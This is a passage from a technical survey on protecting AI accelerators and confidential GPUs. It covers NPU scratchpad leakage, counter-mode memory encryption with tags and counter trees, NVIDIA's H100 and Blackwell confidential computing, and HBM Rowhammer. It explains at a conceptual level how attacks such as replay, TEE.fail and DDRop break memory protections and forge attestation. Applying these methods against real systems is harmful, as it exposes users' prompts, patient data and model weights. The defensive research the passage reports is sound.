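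The copied text had some errors but was still easy to understand. If the attacker's program ran at the wrong moment, it missed a token or captured the same one twice, and sometimes it produced a related word, such as the name of a different technology company. However, Sorensen and Khlaaf had replaced one multiplication routine in the victim's software, llama.cpp, with a more conventional one that kept the whole input in local memory. They believe the attack would also work against the original routine with a more complex calculation, but they did not demonstrate it.

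They tested GPUs from seven vendors, and the position on 1 February 2024 was as follows.

| Vendor | Did data leak? | Fixes by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | A17 and M3 chips fixed; an older iPad no longer leaked, but an M2 MacBook Air did |
| AMD | Yes | None; AMD was still investigating |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Not in the original tests, but Google found affected models | Driver release in December 2023 |
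| NVIDIA and Arm | No, as both companies confirmed | None needed |
| Intel | No leak found; Intel did not reply | None |

NVIDIA may have avoided the problem because researchers had already exposed it in the company's GPUs. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) showed that one program could recover another's data from an NVIDIA GPU's main memory because the memory had not been cleared. The later findings on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm chips suggest that the rest of the industry did not learn from this.

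The attack worked between users of the same Linux server, even when their programs ran in separate containers, which normally keep applications apart. It was harder on phones, where Sorensen and Khlaaf could not keep a malicious app running on the GPU in the background. They thought large cloud providers were probably safe, because those providers rarely let customers share a GPU without physically dividing it. Web pages could not use the attack, since browsers clear the memory it reads and check access to it.

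An open-source driver for AMD's GPUs wiped local memory after the victim's program ended, but it did so in a separate job, so an attacker's job could run between the two and read the data. Clearing works only if no other program can run before it finishes. Application developers can have their own GPU programs erase the memory before they end, but much of their GPU code is in libraries they didn't write, and compilers may remove the erasing step because it appears to have no purpose.

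### Do NPUs clear their scratchpads?

There is little public evidence on this for NPUs. Feng and colleagues, who designed sNPU to isolate jobs inside the chip, warn that encrypting main memory doesn't protect data in the scratchpad. They describe a phone design that switches the whole NPU into a secure mode for protected work and has to clear sensitive data at each switch. Some phone makers instead reserve one NPU core for protected jobs. Neither arrangement covers the case where two ordinary apps use the NPU one after the other.

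In a November 2025 bulletin, Intel reported that its Windows NPU driver failed to clear sensitive information before releasing a resource for reuse. Intel rated the flaw as low severity and did not specify whether the resource was the scratchpad.

Naskar proposes a hardware circuit that wipes the scratchpad whenever the operating system interrupts a protected job, so that a hostile operating system can't skip the step. The delay is roughly

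T = scratchpad size ÷ scratchpad bandwidth + time to save the job's state

and the first term dominates. Clearing 4,096 KB at 200 GB/s, for instance, would take about 21 microseconds. For a model that produces 25 tokens a second, even 33 interruptions per token would add less than 2 per cent for clearing. The interrupted job also has to reload its current tile from main memory, which adds to the delay. Unless jobs switch far more often than this, speed is a weak reason not to clear the scratchpad.

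Even with clearing, a program can detect when another is using the NPU. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports experiments on Apple's M1 chip, whose NPU runs one job at a time. When two programs submit work, each has to wait for the other, so a program can time its own small jobs to detect the other's. Heavy copying in main memory added only 4 microseconds to the delay, which shows that the signal comes from the NPU's queue.

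This reveals when another program is running a model and roughly how busy it keeps the NPU, but not the size of individual operations. Two programs that are supposed to be isolated could also communicate this way at about 20 to 50 bits a second, fast enough to send a 128-bit encryption key in three to six seconds. For most users the leak is minor, although it could reveal when someone uses a particular feature, such as dictation.

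In the same study, three programs ran different models at once and checked their results over 3,000 rounds, which showed no interference. This is good evidence that the programs did not overwrite one another's data, but weaker evidence that one program could not read data left behind by another, since reading it would not change anyone's results.

### Remedies and their limits

Blocking apps from the driver is the quickest way to reduce the risk, since a flaw that an app can't reach is much harder to exploit. Samsung restricted access to its NPU driver in mid-2021. But an ordinary app could still reach the flaw that STAR Labs reported in 2024, so the restriction evidently didn't cover every later device or route. A system service can also undo a block by passing the app a connection to the driver, as on the Qualcomm phones Jenkins describes. A safer service would accept a small set of requests,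 check each one and not share the connection with the app.

IOMMU rules limit the damage from a compromised accelerator. For example, they would help against an attacker who had taken over Hexagon and tried to read unrelated memory. But they don't stop the Samsung and Qualcomm driver exploits, because in those the main processor corrupts its own kernel memory, and its writes never pass through the IOMMU.

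Moving the driver out of the kernel addresses that problem, because an attacker who took over the driver would gain only the driver's privileges. These would still include access to other apps' NPU data. The kernel would also have to keep control of the IOMMU, or the attacker could order the NPU to read the rest of memory. Each request would need extra communication between programs, which matters more for many short jobs than for a few long ones. The small secure driver in the *TZ-LLM* prototype suggests that little of the driver code has to be trusted.

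Memory-safe languages such as Rust would prevent many of these mistakes. The compiler rejects ordinary code that frees the same memory twice, and a write beyond the end of a buffer stops with an error instead of corrupting the kernel. That error may still crash the device. Drivers need some code outside these checks to manage memory shared with hardware, and the compiler can't determine whether Hexagon has finished with a buffer. Changing the language also wouldn't fix unsafe installer permissions or stop Hexagon from accepting old signed libraries.

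Longer update periods help only if fixes arrive quickly. Panasonic released Intel's February 2026 fix for two of its computer lines within two days, according to Panasonic's *Intel® NPU Driver Vulnerability Information (INTEL-SA-01403)* (2026). Samsung took almost six months to fix the flaw that STAR Labs reported. Qualcomm missed the usual 90-day deadline for two of the six flaws described in Jenkins's research, and one remained unfixed after 145 days. Phone makers then have to build Qualcomm's fixes into their own updates, and a phone whose support has ended may never receive them.

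## From 2020: encrypting accelerator memory

Neither repairing an NPU's driver nor using TrustZone stops someone who taps the wires between the chip and its memory. Processor designers already protected against this by encrypting everything that leaves the chip and checking everything that comes back. On an accelerator, this added a lot of overhead because neural networks move so much data. From 2020, researchers showed that they could remove most of that overhead by taking advantage of the regular way networks use memory.

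### Encryption with a counter

AES, the standard cipher for this, encrypts data in 16-byte blocks with a secret key. If the chip encrypted each block directly, identical blocks would look identical in memory. An observer could see where values repeat, a leak like the one Yuan and colleagues used to recover weights from encrypted memory. The chip would also have to wait for each block to arrive before it could start decrypting it.

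Counter mode avoids both problems. Each block of memory has a version number, which goes up at every write. The chip feeds the block's address and version number into AES and combines the output, called a pad, with the data:

ciphertext = data XOR AES(key, address, version number)

XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the data is 0101 and the pad is 0011, the memory holds 0110, and applying the pad again restores 0101. As *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* explains, the chip can prepare the pad while the data is still on its way, which hides most of the delay.

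The chip must never use the same pad twice. Suppose it encrypts 0101 and later 1100 with the same pad. XORing the two ciphertexts gives 1001, which is also the XOR of the two original values, so an attacker who knows one value can work out the other. The address gives every location its own pads, and the version number gives each location a new pad at every write.

### Tags, replay and the tree

Counter mode hides data but doesn't protect it from changes. If an attacker flips a bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the data flips after decryption. Someone who knows the model's layout could flip the top exponent bit of an encrypted weight without learning its value, so Rowhammer would be as destructive as before.

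An authentication tag detects such changes. The tag is a short code that the chip computes from the ciphertext, the address, the version number and a secret key, and stores with the block. When the chip reads the block, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. An attacker without the key can't make a valid tag for altered data. The check also fails if an attacker moves a block and its tag to another address, because the address is part of the calculation.

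An attacker can get past the tag check by replaying old data. Suppose the attacker copies a block, its tag and its version number, 7. After the chip writes version 8, the attacker puts the three copies back. They match one another, so the chip accepts the old data. Replay also weakens the encryption, because the chip then reads version 7 from memory, labels its next write version 8, and reuses the pad from the first version 8.

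A tree of counters closes this gap. Each group of, say, eight version numbers shares a counter that rises whenever one of them changes, and the group's tag covers that counter. Eight of these counters share another one above them, and so on up to a root that never leaves the chip. To restore an old version number, the attacker would have to restore every counter above it, including the root. In *MgX*, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) simulated such a tree, in which four levels cover 128 MB and each extra level multiplies the coverage by eight.

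| Protection | Reading the data | Changing or moving a block | Putting back an old block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-mode encryption | Prevented while version numbers are genuine | Not detected | Not detected |
| Encryption and tags | Prevented while version numbers are genuine | Detected | Not detected |
| Encryption, tags and tree | Prevented | Detected | Detected |

### The cost in memory traffic

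An 8-byte tag and an 8-byte version number for every 64 bytes of data add 25 per cent to memory traffic. For the 4 GB language model discussed earlier, an extra 1 GB would cross the bus for every token. This would lower the model's maximum output from 25 tokens a second to 20, not counting the time the chip spends reading the tree.

In *SeDA*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of protection, modelled on Intel's SGX, a protected mode for ordinary processors, with 7-byte version numbers and small caches for the security data. Memory traffic rose by 30 per cent on a server NPU and 28 per cent on a phone NPU, and networks ran 22 and 21 per cent slower. The slowdown is smaller than the extra traffic partly because some layers are limited by the speed of the multipliers. A language model writing an answer to one user is limited mostly by memory speed, so it would probably slow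 down more.

Larger blocks reduce the overhead of tags. One 8-byte tag for every 512 bytes adds only about 1.6 per cent. But the chip has to read a whole block to check its tag, even when it needs only part of the block. The hardware review by Lee and colleagues gives an example in which one layer writes its output in strips of three values and the next reads it in squares of four. Each square overlaps two strips, so the chip fetches six values to use four. Choosing the blocks and tiles together improved performance by up to 33 per cent on the same accelerator.

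### Computing the version numbers

An ordinary processor has to store version numbers because it can't predict where a program will write next, whereas an accelerator follows a schedule that the compiler works out in advance. In 2018, Hua's group exploited this regularity to recover the structure of neural networks from their memory traffic. *MgX* uses the same regularity to protect memory. The chip can calculate each version number from its place in the schedule, so it doesn't need to store the number in outside memory.

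The chip keeps two counters, one for the inputs it has received and one for the models it has loaded. A layer normally writes its output once per input, so the version number can be the input number followed by the layer number. When layer 3 processes input 17, its output gets version 17-3. When layer 4 reads that output, the chip can work out the same version number from the input and layer numbers. A layer that writes partial results twice gets two version numbers. The weights don't change during inference, so they can all use the model number as their version number.

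If a version number has 64 bits and 8 of them identify the layer, the chip can process 2⁵⁶ inputs, about 72 quadrillion, before it needs a new key. The method also works for networks that skip some calculations depending on the input, because version numbers can be skipped as long as the chip never uses the same one twice for the same address.

This makes the tree unnecessary, because an attacker can't put back an old number that was never in outside memory. Only the tags remain there, and each can cover as much data as the accelerator moves at once. With one tag per kilobyte, Hua and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 1 per cent on four image networks. *MGX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022), a later version, covered a wider range of networks and reported an average slowdown of 4 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for conventional protection.

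When Xuan and colleagues simulated MGX themselves, the slowdown ranged from 2.9 per cent on a phone NPU with one tag per 512 bytes to 11 per cent with one tag per 64 bytes. The "near-zero" overhead in the titles of both MGX papers therefore depends on using large blocks.

### Removing the host and the tags

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, describes a design that protects data even from the main processor that controls the accelerator. The processor still chooses which operations to run, but the accelerator has no instruction that outputs private data unencrypted. A user checks the chip's certificate, agrees on a key with the chip, sends encrypted weights and inputs, and receives an encrypted answer.

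The untrusted processor can supply the version numbers for reading a layer's data, since a wrong number only makes the data decrypt to nonsense. A hostile operator can therefore spoil an answer but not read it. Users who want proof that the answer is right can turn on tags. The chip then signs a fingerprint of the input, weights, instructions and output.

Hua and colleagues built the encryption-only version on an FPGA. It slowed four image networks by at most 3.1 per cent, or at most 1.9 per cent with one more encryption engine. Setting up a session took 23 milliseconds, and loading the weights took another 2 to 43. This version can't detect flipped bits, and they only simulated the version with tags. Their text gives the tagged version's average slowdown as 1.05 per cent, but their table shows one network, VGG, taking 1.05 times as long as normal, a 5 per cent slowdown. The higher figure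 fits better with the 4 per cent in the later MGX paper.

In *TNPU*, Lee, Kim and colleagues considered an NPU built into the main chip, as in a phone. They assumed a malicious operating system and an attacker with physical access. TNPU also keeps its version numbers on the chip and uses no tree.

SeDA reduces the remaining overhead, which comes from the tags. It XORs the tags of all the blocks in a layer into one, which is small enough to stay on the chip. Each block's tag includes the block's position, because XOR gives the same result in any order and an attacker could otherwise rearrange the blocks in a layer undetected. The chip can check a layer's tag only after it has read the whole layer. Until then it is calculating with unchecked data, so it should withhold its output until the check succeeds.

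SeDA's method of saving encryption hardware is more doubtful. An AES engine produces 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four engines or four runs of one engine. Sharing one pad across the block would be unsafe because neural network data contains many zeros. Zeros XORed with the pad give the pad itself, so the most common piece of ciphertext would probably reveal it. SeDA instead makes one pad and XORs it with several round keys, which AES derives from its secret key.

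The 2026 successor to SeDA, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators*, argues that each resulting pad still looks random. That is true of each pad alone, but if every block uses the same round keys, the difference between the pads at any two positions is the same in every block. Where the data at both positions is zero, the ciphertexts reveal this difference, which an attacker can then apply to other blocks. The difference also depends on the secret key, so leaking it could put the key at risk. Chip makers would need independent cryptographers to examine this shortcut before relying on it.

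| Design | Attackers it addresses | Evidence | Slowdown during inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Hostile host, access to memory or bus | Simulation | Under 1% (2020), 4% on average (2022) |
| GuardNN | Hostile host, access to memory or bus | FPGA for encryption, simulation for tags | Up to 3.1% for encryption, 5% on VGG with tags |
| SeDA | Physical or software access to memory or bus | Simulation | Under 1% |
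| SeDA's successor | Physical or software access to memory or bus | Simulation | Negligible, with under 1.6% more memory energy |

None of these four designs addresses power or radio measurements. The simulated accelerators also have slow memory by current standards, between 10 and 20 GB/s in the two SeDA papers. Hua and colleagues estimated that 344 small AES engines, using about 1.3 watts in total, could keep up with the 34 GB/s memory of Google's first TPU. At that efficiency, encrypting the 22,000 GB/s of memory traffic in an NVIDIA Rubin GPU would take more than 800 watts. Newer manufacturing and better engines would reduce this considerably, but Lee and colleagues' review still lists very fast memory as an unsolved problem for these designs.

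### Protecting data inside the NPU

Memory encryption can't stop one job from reading what another left in the scratchpad. To prevent this, sNPU, which Feng and colleagues published in 2024, adds one bit to each scratchpad line to mark it as secure or ordinary. If the scratchpad belongs to a single core, a job can't read a line whose mark differs from its own. It can overwrite the line, but that destroys the old contents and changes the mark. If several cores share the scratchpad, ordinary jobs can neither read nor overwrite secure lines.

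In NPUs with several cores, the cores pass results to each other over an internal network. A hostile scheduler could place its own job on a core that is about to receive someone else's results. In sNPU, each message begins with the sender's mark, and an ordinary core rejects messages from a secure one. A small trusted program also checks the layout of the cores before a secure job starts. A job designed for a two-by-two square could exchange data with the wrong cores if the driver assigned it four in a row.

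sNPU also checks each transfer request once, instead of checking every packet as an IOMMU does. This takes about 5 per cent as many lookups and eliminates the IOMMU's slowdown. Feng and colleagues tested the design in a detailed simulation running on FPGAs. It was as fast as an unprotected NPU and needed about 1 per cent more memory hardware. These results leave out the time to decrypt the model beforehand.

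The alternative, clearing the scratchpad, slowed networks by about 25 per cent when the NPU could switch jobs after every tile, because the NPU also had to save and restore each job's data. Switching less often reduced the slowdown but made urgent jobs wait longer.

The extra bit separates secure jobs from ordinary ones but doesn't separate ordinary jobs from each other, so one ordinary app could still read what another left behind. More bits would allow more groups but require more hardware. A device in an attacker's possession would also need encrypted memory.

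### What encryption leaves open

Encryption doesn't hide the pattern of memory traffic, which can reveal a network's structure. MGX and GuardNN avoid the problem by treating the structure as public. Encryption also doesn't help against voltage glitches or radio measurements, which target the chip while it is working on unencrypted data.

Tags show that the data in memory is what the chip last wrote there, but not that the data was correct. If a camera photographs a road sign with a deceptive sticker on it, the chip will still encrypt and authenticate the misleading picture. Tags also detect damage without repairing it. An attacker who can flip bits may no longer be able to change the chip's output, but can still make the chip stop or reload its data, which could be dangerous in a moving car.

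### What commercial chips do

Encryption, tags and a tree all work together in a commercial product, SGX. But it was made for ordinary processors, and it protected only 128 MB of memory when *GuardNN* was published, so neural networks ran 5 to 20 times slower.

The commercial phone NPUs that Feng and colleagues describe rely on TrustZone's access controls. Research on these designs doesn't establish which NPUs and edge chips now on sale encrypt their memory, or which also check its integrity.

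Software tests can't easily show whether a chip encrypts its memory, because the chip normally decrypts the data before any program sees it. Naskar, for example, recovered weights from a Jetson board using administrator rights rather than a probe, which would have worked with or without memory encryption. For the same reason, encrypting all memory with a single key can protect against a probe but not against a hostile operating system.

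A company choosing an edge chip should therefore ask whether the encryption covers the NPU's buffers and whether the chip detects altered data and replay. If the data sheet lists only "memory encryption", the chip may detect neither. Without clear answers, the company should assume that someone with the device and the right equipment can read the model from its LPDDR.

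## From 2022: confidential computing on GPUs

A hospital that runs a language model on patient records using a rented cloud GPU normally has to trust the cloud company's administrators, its software and anyone who can open the server. Confidential computing hardware is meant to make that trust unnecessary. NVIDIA announced the H100 in 2022, and *PipeLLM* (2024) describes it as the first commercial GPU with this capability. The H100 encrypts the PCIe link from which Zhu and colleagues had copied whole models. But its protection depends on a second protected system in the main processor, which researchers broke in 2025 and 2026 by attaching cheap devices to its memory.

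### Two protected areas and a link between them

NVIDIA publishes little about how the design works internally. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design from patents, talks, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

NVIDIA's confidential computing feature works only with a confidential virtual machine (VM) on the CPU, which holds the private data before it goes to the GPU and has full control over how the GPU is set up. Cloud servers run many VMs, each of which behaves like a separate computer, under a program called the hypervisor that can ordinarily read all of them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP make VMs confidential by encrypting each one's memory with its own key and keeping the hypervisor out.

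On the GPU, most of the memory becomes a protected region. A firewall stops the rest of the server from reading this region over PCIe and hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million possible register positions. About 8 per cent returned a value with confidential computing off, but only 1,042 positions did with it on. NVIDIA doesn't document what these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is harmless.

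The data in the protected region is not encrypted. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data have to be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it works on them. Descriptions of the product can obscure this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), for example, lists GPU memory among the places where data stays encrypted. The contents of the HBM are protected by the firewall and by a package that is hard to open without destroying the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who try to open the package. NVIDIA doesn't promise availability either, since whoever controls the server can always switch it off.

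### Proving that the machine is genuine

Before sending anything private, the hospital needs evidence that it is dealing with a real protected machine. Attestation provides this evidence.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses. When the GPU starts, it checks the signature on each piece of firmware, much as an edge device does in secure boot. It then derives a second key from a secret stored in the fuses and measurements (fingerprints) of the firmware. The GPU uses this second key to sign its attestation reports.

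A program inside the VM checks the report. It first follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU up to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with an NVIDIA server whether any have been revoked. The program uses its own copy of the root certificate so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one. It then verifies the report's signature and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for genuine firmware. If they all match, the user can put the GPU into service.

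The VM runs this check, so a malicious VM could report success whatever the GPU sent. A remote customer therefore needs a second report, signed by the processor, that includes a fingerprint of the software the VM started with. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, the GPU's evidence is of little use.

### Following a prompt to the GPU and back

Suppose the hospital has checked both reports and sends a prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM. The processor works on the prompt in plaintext and encrypts whatever it writes to the VM's private memory. The GPU can't read that memory, so the VM has to encrypt the data again with a key it shares with the GPU and put the result in a staging buffer, an ordinary area of memory that both can reach.

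A transfer engine on the GPU copies the encrypted data across PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. A counter that changes with every message makes replayed messages fail the check. Results return by the same route in reverse. At start-up, an H100 and its VM agree on one secret, from which they derive 44 keys for their channels.

| Where the prompt or answer is | Form | What keeps the operator out |
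|---|---|---|
| Network and host software | Encrypted | The user's connection to the VM |
| Inside the processor | Plaintext | The processor's access controls |
| The VM's private memory | Encrypted | The VM's memory key and access controls |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted | Keys shared by the VM and the GPU |
| Inside the GPU and its HBM | Plaintext | The firewall and the chip package |
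| Links between GPUs | Plaintext on the H100, encrypted on Blackwell | Nothing on the H100, link keys on Blackwell |

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks on six routes between the VM and the GPU. On the route for control commands, the driver encrypted the contents but left the queue's metadata readable. Someone who controlled the server could see when the driver called the GPU and sometimes infer the type of call. By changing the pointers in the queue, they could also repeat, drop or reorder calls. Timing revealed some information about transfer sizes, and the signals that report when the GPU has finished clearing memory had no protection. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too.

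None of these leaks exposed a prompt or a weight. But prompts and weights pass through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, so Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA requested but had to infer the rest. When Asad and Grunseid later copied 8.25 GiB out of a GPU, the encryption library on the processor decrypted 8.44 GiB, which is some direct evidence that bulk data crosses the link encrypted.

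### What Blackwell changed

The first H100 software gave each confidential VM a single GPU. Later versions allowed several, but didn't encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, because encryption would have slowed it down. Anyone who could tap those links or their switches might read parts of a calculation spread over several GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid ran models with this encryption on eight B200 GPUs.

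Another expected improvement is trusted I/O, which would let an approved GPU read a VM's private memory directly while the PCIe hardware encrypts the traffic. This would remove the staging buffers and the risk that a programmer leaves unprotected data in them. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained its first support for trusted I/O only in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid found the buffers still in use in tests they published that June. Neither study covers Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

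### How much slower the models run

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared the same models on the same server with protection on and off. They report a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent for running language models on a well-configured system. In other tests, output fell by up to about 48 per cent, mostly because of the serving software.

Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, the command crosses an encrypted control channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and involved about 185 such commands:

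185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

That predicts a step of about 6.7 milliseconds, and the measured time was 6.79. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179, although encrypting the data used almost no processor time. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. vLLM bundled some of them in this test, and with bundling off it lost about 48 per cent of its output. In a synthetic test, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the commands separately, but 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle.

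Reading back the answer can also slow a single GPU considerably. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied to the processor. With protection on, the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, had to wait for each copy to finish. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread restored the overlap. In June 2026 the released serving programs did not yet include this change by default, so customers who installed one unmodified could expect the full slowdown.

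Encrypting NVLink reduced its bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent, and software can't remove this loss. The resulting slowdown depends on how much of their time the GPUs spend exchanging data. They exchange a lot while processing a prompt and much less while generating each token, so the average delay per output token is smaller for a long answer.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard SGLang | 34 to 39% |
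| One GPU, patched SGLang | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit | 13% more time per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit | 24% more time per step |

Long prompts can raise or lower the slowdown, depending on how the operator divides the model between GPUs. When two GPUs shared the attention calculation, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, the slowdown grew from 9 to 14.5 per cent as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a test of a different model, with each GPU doing its own attention calculations, the slowdown shrank from 11 to 2 per cent. Both tests used short answers and settings that exaggerate the slowdown, so the direction of the change is more informative than the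 exact figures.

Loading a model also takes longer. The encrypted PCIe link carried between 3.5 and 10 GB/s in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. Loading 100 GB of weights would take 10 to 29 seconds instead of two. The delay matters mainly for servers that switch models often.

### Cheap devices on the memory bus

Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's overhead but took its security for granted. They wrongly assumed, for example, that TDX detects replayed memory. Intel's original SGX did detect it, but only for a small amount of memory. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), today's designs drop this guarantee, known as freshness, to cover all the memory in a cloud server. Without it, the processor accepts old data that still decrypts correctly.

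Researchers have used memory interposers, small circuits that sit between a memory module and the processor, to exploit weaknesses in this kind of encryption. The first of three such attacks, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham in 2025. Its interposer redirected memory addresses so that two led to the same place, which let an attacker reach protected memory through the second address. KU Leuven (2025) put the cost at under €50 and said the attack leaves no trace. SecurityWeek reports that brief physical access is enough. The attack read SGX-protected data in plaintext and broke SEV's attestation on fully patched machines. An attacker could in principle use a forged SEV report to deceive a GPU customer too, but this interposer worked only with DDR4, the older type of server memory.

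TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended the threat to DDR5. The Hacker News (2025) describes an interposer, built for under $1,000 from off-the-shelf parts, that can inspect all the memory traffic in a DDR5 server. It records the traffic without altering it, and the recorded data is encrypted. But a value that repeats at the same address produces the same ciphertext each time, which is the weakness that Yuan and colleagues exploited. Suppose a program stores one of 16 possible values at some address, depending on part of a secret key. An attacker who has learned which ciphertext goes with each value can read that part of the key from the recording, and can repeat this for the other parts. Intel (2025) describes the result as a dictionary for translating ciphertext into plaintext.

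The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). It extracted cryptographic keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, and SecurityWeek reports that attackers can also use stolen attestation keys to compromise NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing. Intel's list of affected processors includes the Xeon 6, the processor family used in Asad and Grunseid's B200 server.

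This attack works even if the GPU has no fault. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a report that an ordinary VM is a protected one running approved software. The attacker connects this VM to a real H100, whose own report correctly shows that it is genuine and in confidential mode. Both reports pass, the hospital sends its prompt, and the attacker reads it in the VM. The key can come from a different server, such as one the attacker owns, and would work until the chip maker revoked it, unless the customer accepted only particular machines.

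The third attack, DDRop, became public in September 2026. DDR5 makes Battering RAM's address trick impractical, so DDRop instead makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The processor then reads the old contents as if they were new. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install a device, and does everything else remotely. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 worth of parts for each device, not counting development and assembly.

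On TDX, this was enough to take over the tables that determine which memory each VM can reach. When Intel's trusted firmware creates a new page of such a table, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so entries the attacker prepared earlier remain. The attacker's VM can then read and write any physical address in the server.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to switch a victim's VM into debug mode, in which the hypervisor can copy the VM's memory in plaintext. The debug setting is encrypted with the victim's key, so they could only overwrite it with effectively random data, which gave each attempt a 50 per cent chance of success. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation showed nothing unusual. They also used the access to assign the launch fingerprint of a legitimate VM to one of their own, which could contain any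 backdoor, and TDX produced a valid report for it. TDX has an optional, stronger integrity mode that would prevent the debug attack but not the forgery.

These attacks target processors, but they also have consequences for GPUs because of NVIDIA's design. A forged fingerprint would allow the same impersonation as a stolen attestation key. A copy of a victim's memory could also contain the keys for its GPU link, along with any prompts and weights waiting to be sent over it.

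| Attack | Cost of device | Access needed | What the attacker gained | Could it undermine GPU attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | Brief physical access to a DDR4 server | SGX data in plaintext, broken SEV attestation | In principle, on DDR4 servers |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Physical access to a DDR5 server, control of its kernel | Keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys | Yes, with stolen attestation keys |
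| DDRop, 2026 | $159 in parts | One brief visit to a DDR5 server, control of its software | A TDX victim's memory, forged TDX attestation | Yes, by inference from the design |

### The dispute over physical access

The processor makers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that TEE.fail exposes encrypted data, but AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel likewise says that TEE.fail does not change its earlier position on such attacks. Published documents from both companies set this limit. Restoring freshness would also slow these servers down, as SGX-style protection did in Xuan and colleagues' simulations, and a server has far more memory to protect than SGX did.

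The researchers reply that customers buy confidential computing so they don't have to trust whoever holds the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the technology is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can physically reach the server. They also mention interposers planted during shipping and access that a government compels. Schneier likewise objects that physical access is the threat these products are supposed to address. The article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* partly blames exaggerated promises from companies that sell or use the technology.

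NVIDIA's position in this dispute is awkward. As Gu and colleagues describe its threat model, the attacker may have physical access to the server, tamper with traffic between the processor and GPU, and even unplug the GPU. That model covers a probe on the PCIe link, but AMD and Intel exclude a probe on the processor's memory bus, which carries the same prompt a moment earlier. Encrypting PCIe traffic is still worthwhile because a hostile hypervisor could otherwise read the data in the staging buffer without a probe. But a customer who needs protection from physical attacks gets only the processor's weaker guarantee.

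The researchers have the stronger case when the provider is the suspected attacker. The vendors' limit is reasonable for a customer who trusts the provider's buildings and staff but worries about intruders and other tenants, since a remote intruder can't install an interposer. Confidential computing also makes spying harder for a dishonest administrator, who has to tamper with hardware instead of just running a few commands.

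Even that customer has to consider software-only attacks. XCA's *Mior* (2026), also published in September, describes one against SEV-SNP. When an AMD server starts, a security processor sets up the table that records which VM owns each page of memory. Mior changes the routing inside the chip so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The start-up checks pass, but the table in memory is never set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a VM's memory or forge its attestation reports. A forged report would mislead a GPU customer just as a stolen key would.

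## From 2023: testing high-bandwidth memory for bit flips

The firewall and package that protect a confidential GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may not stop Rowhammer, because the attack works without a probe or permission to read the data. In 2023 a team at ETH Zürich published the first detailed measurements of Rowhammer in HBM. Bits flipped in every row the team tested, though under laboratory conditions that a program on a GPU can't fully reproduce.

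### Inside the stack

An HBM stack consists of several thin DRAM chips, called dies, on top of a base die. Tiny vertical wires known as through-silicon vias connect the DRAM dies to the base die, which passes data between them and the processor. The stack and the processor sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a slice of silicon that contains the wiring between them. (It has nothing to do with the memory interposers that attackers plug into servers.)

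Each stack has several independent channels. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) describes a 4 GiB stack with 8 channels and 256 banks, each with 16,384 rows of 1 KiB. HBM4 allows up to 16 DRAM dies and 32 channels per stack.

### How well the package keeps probes out

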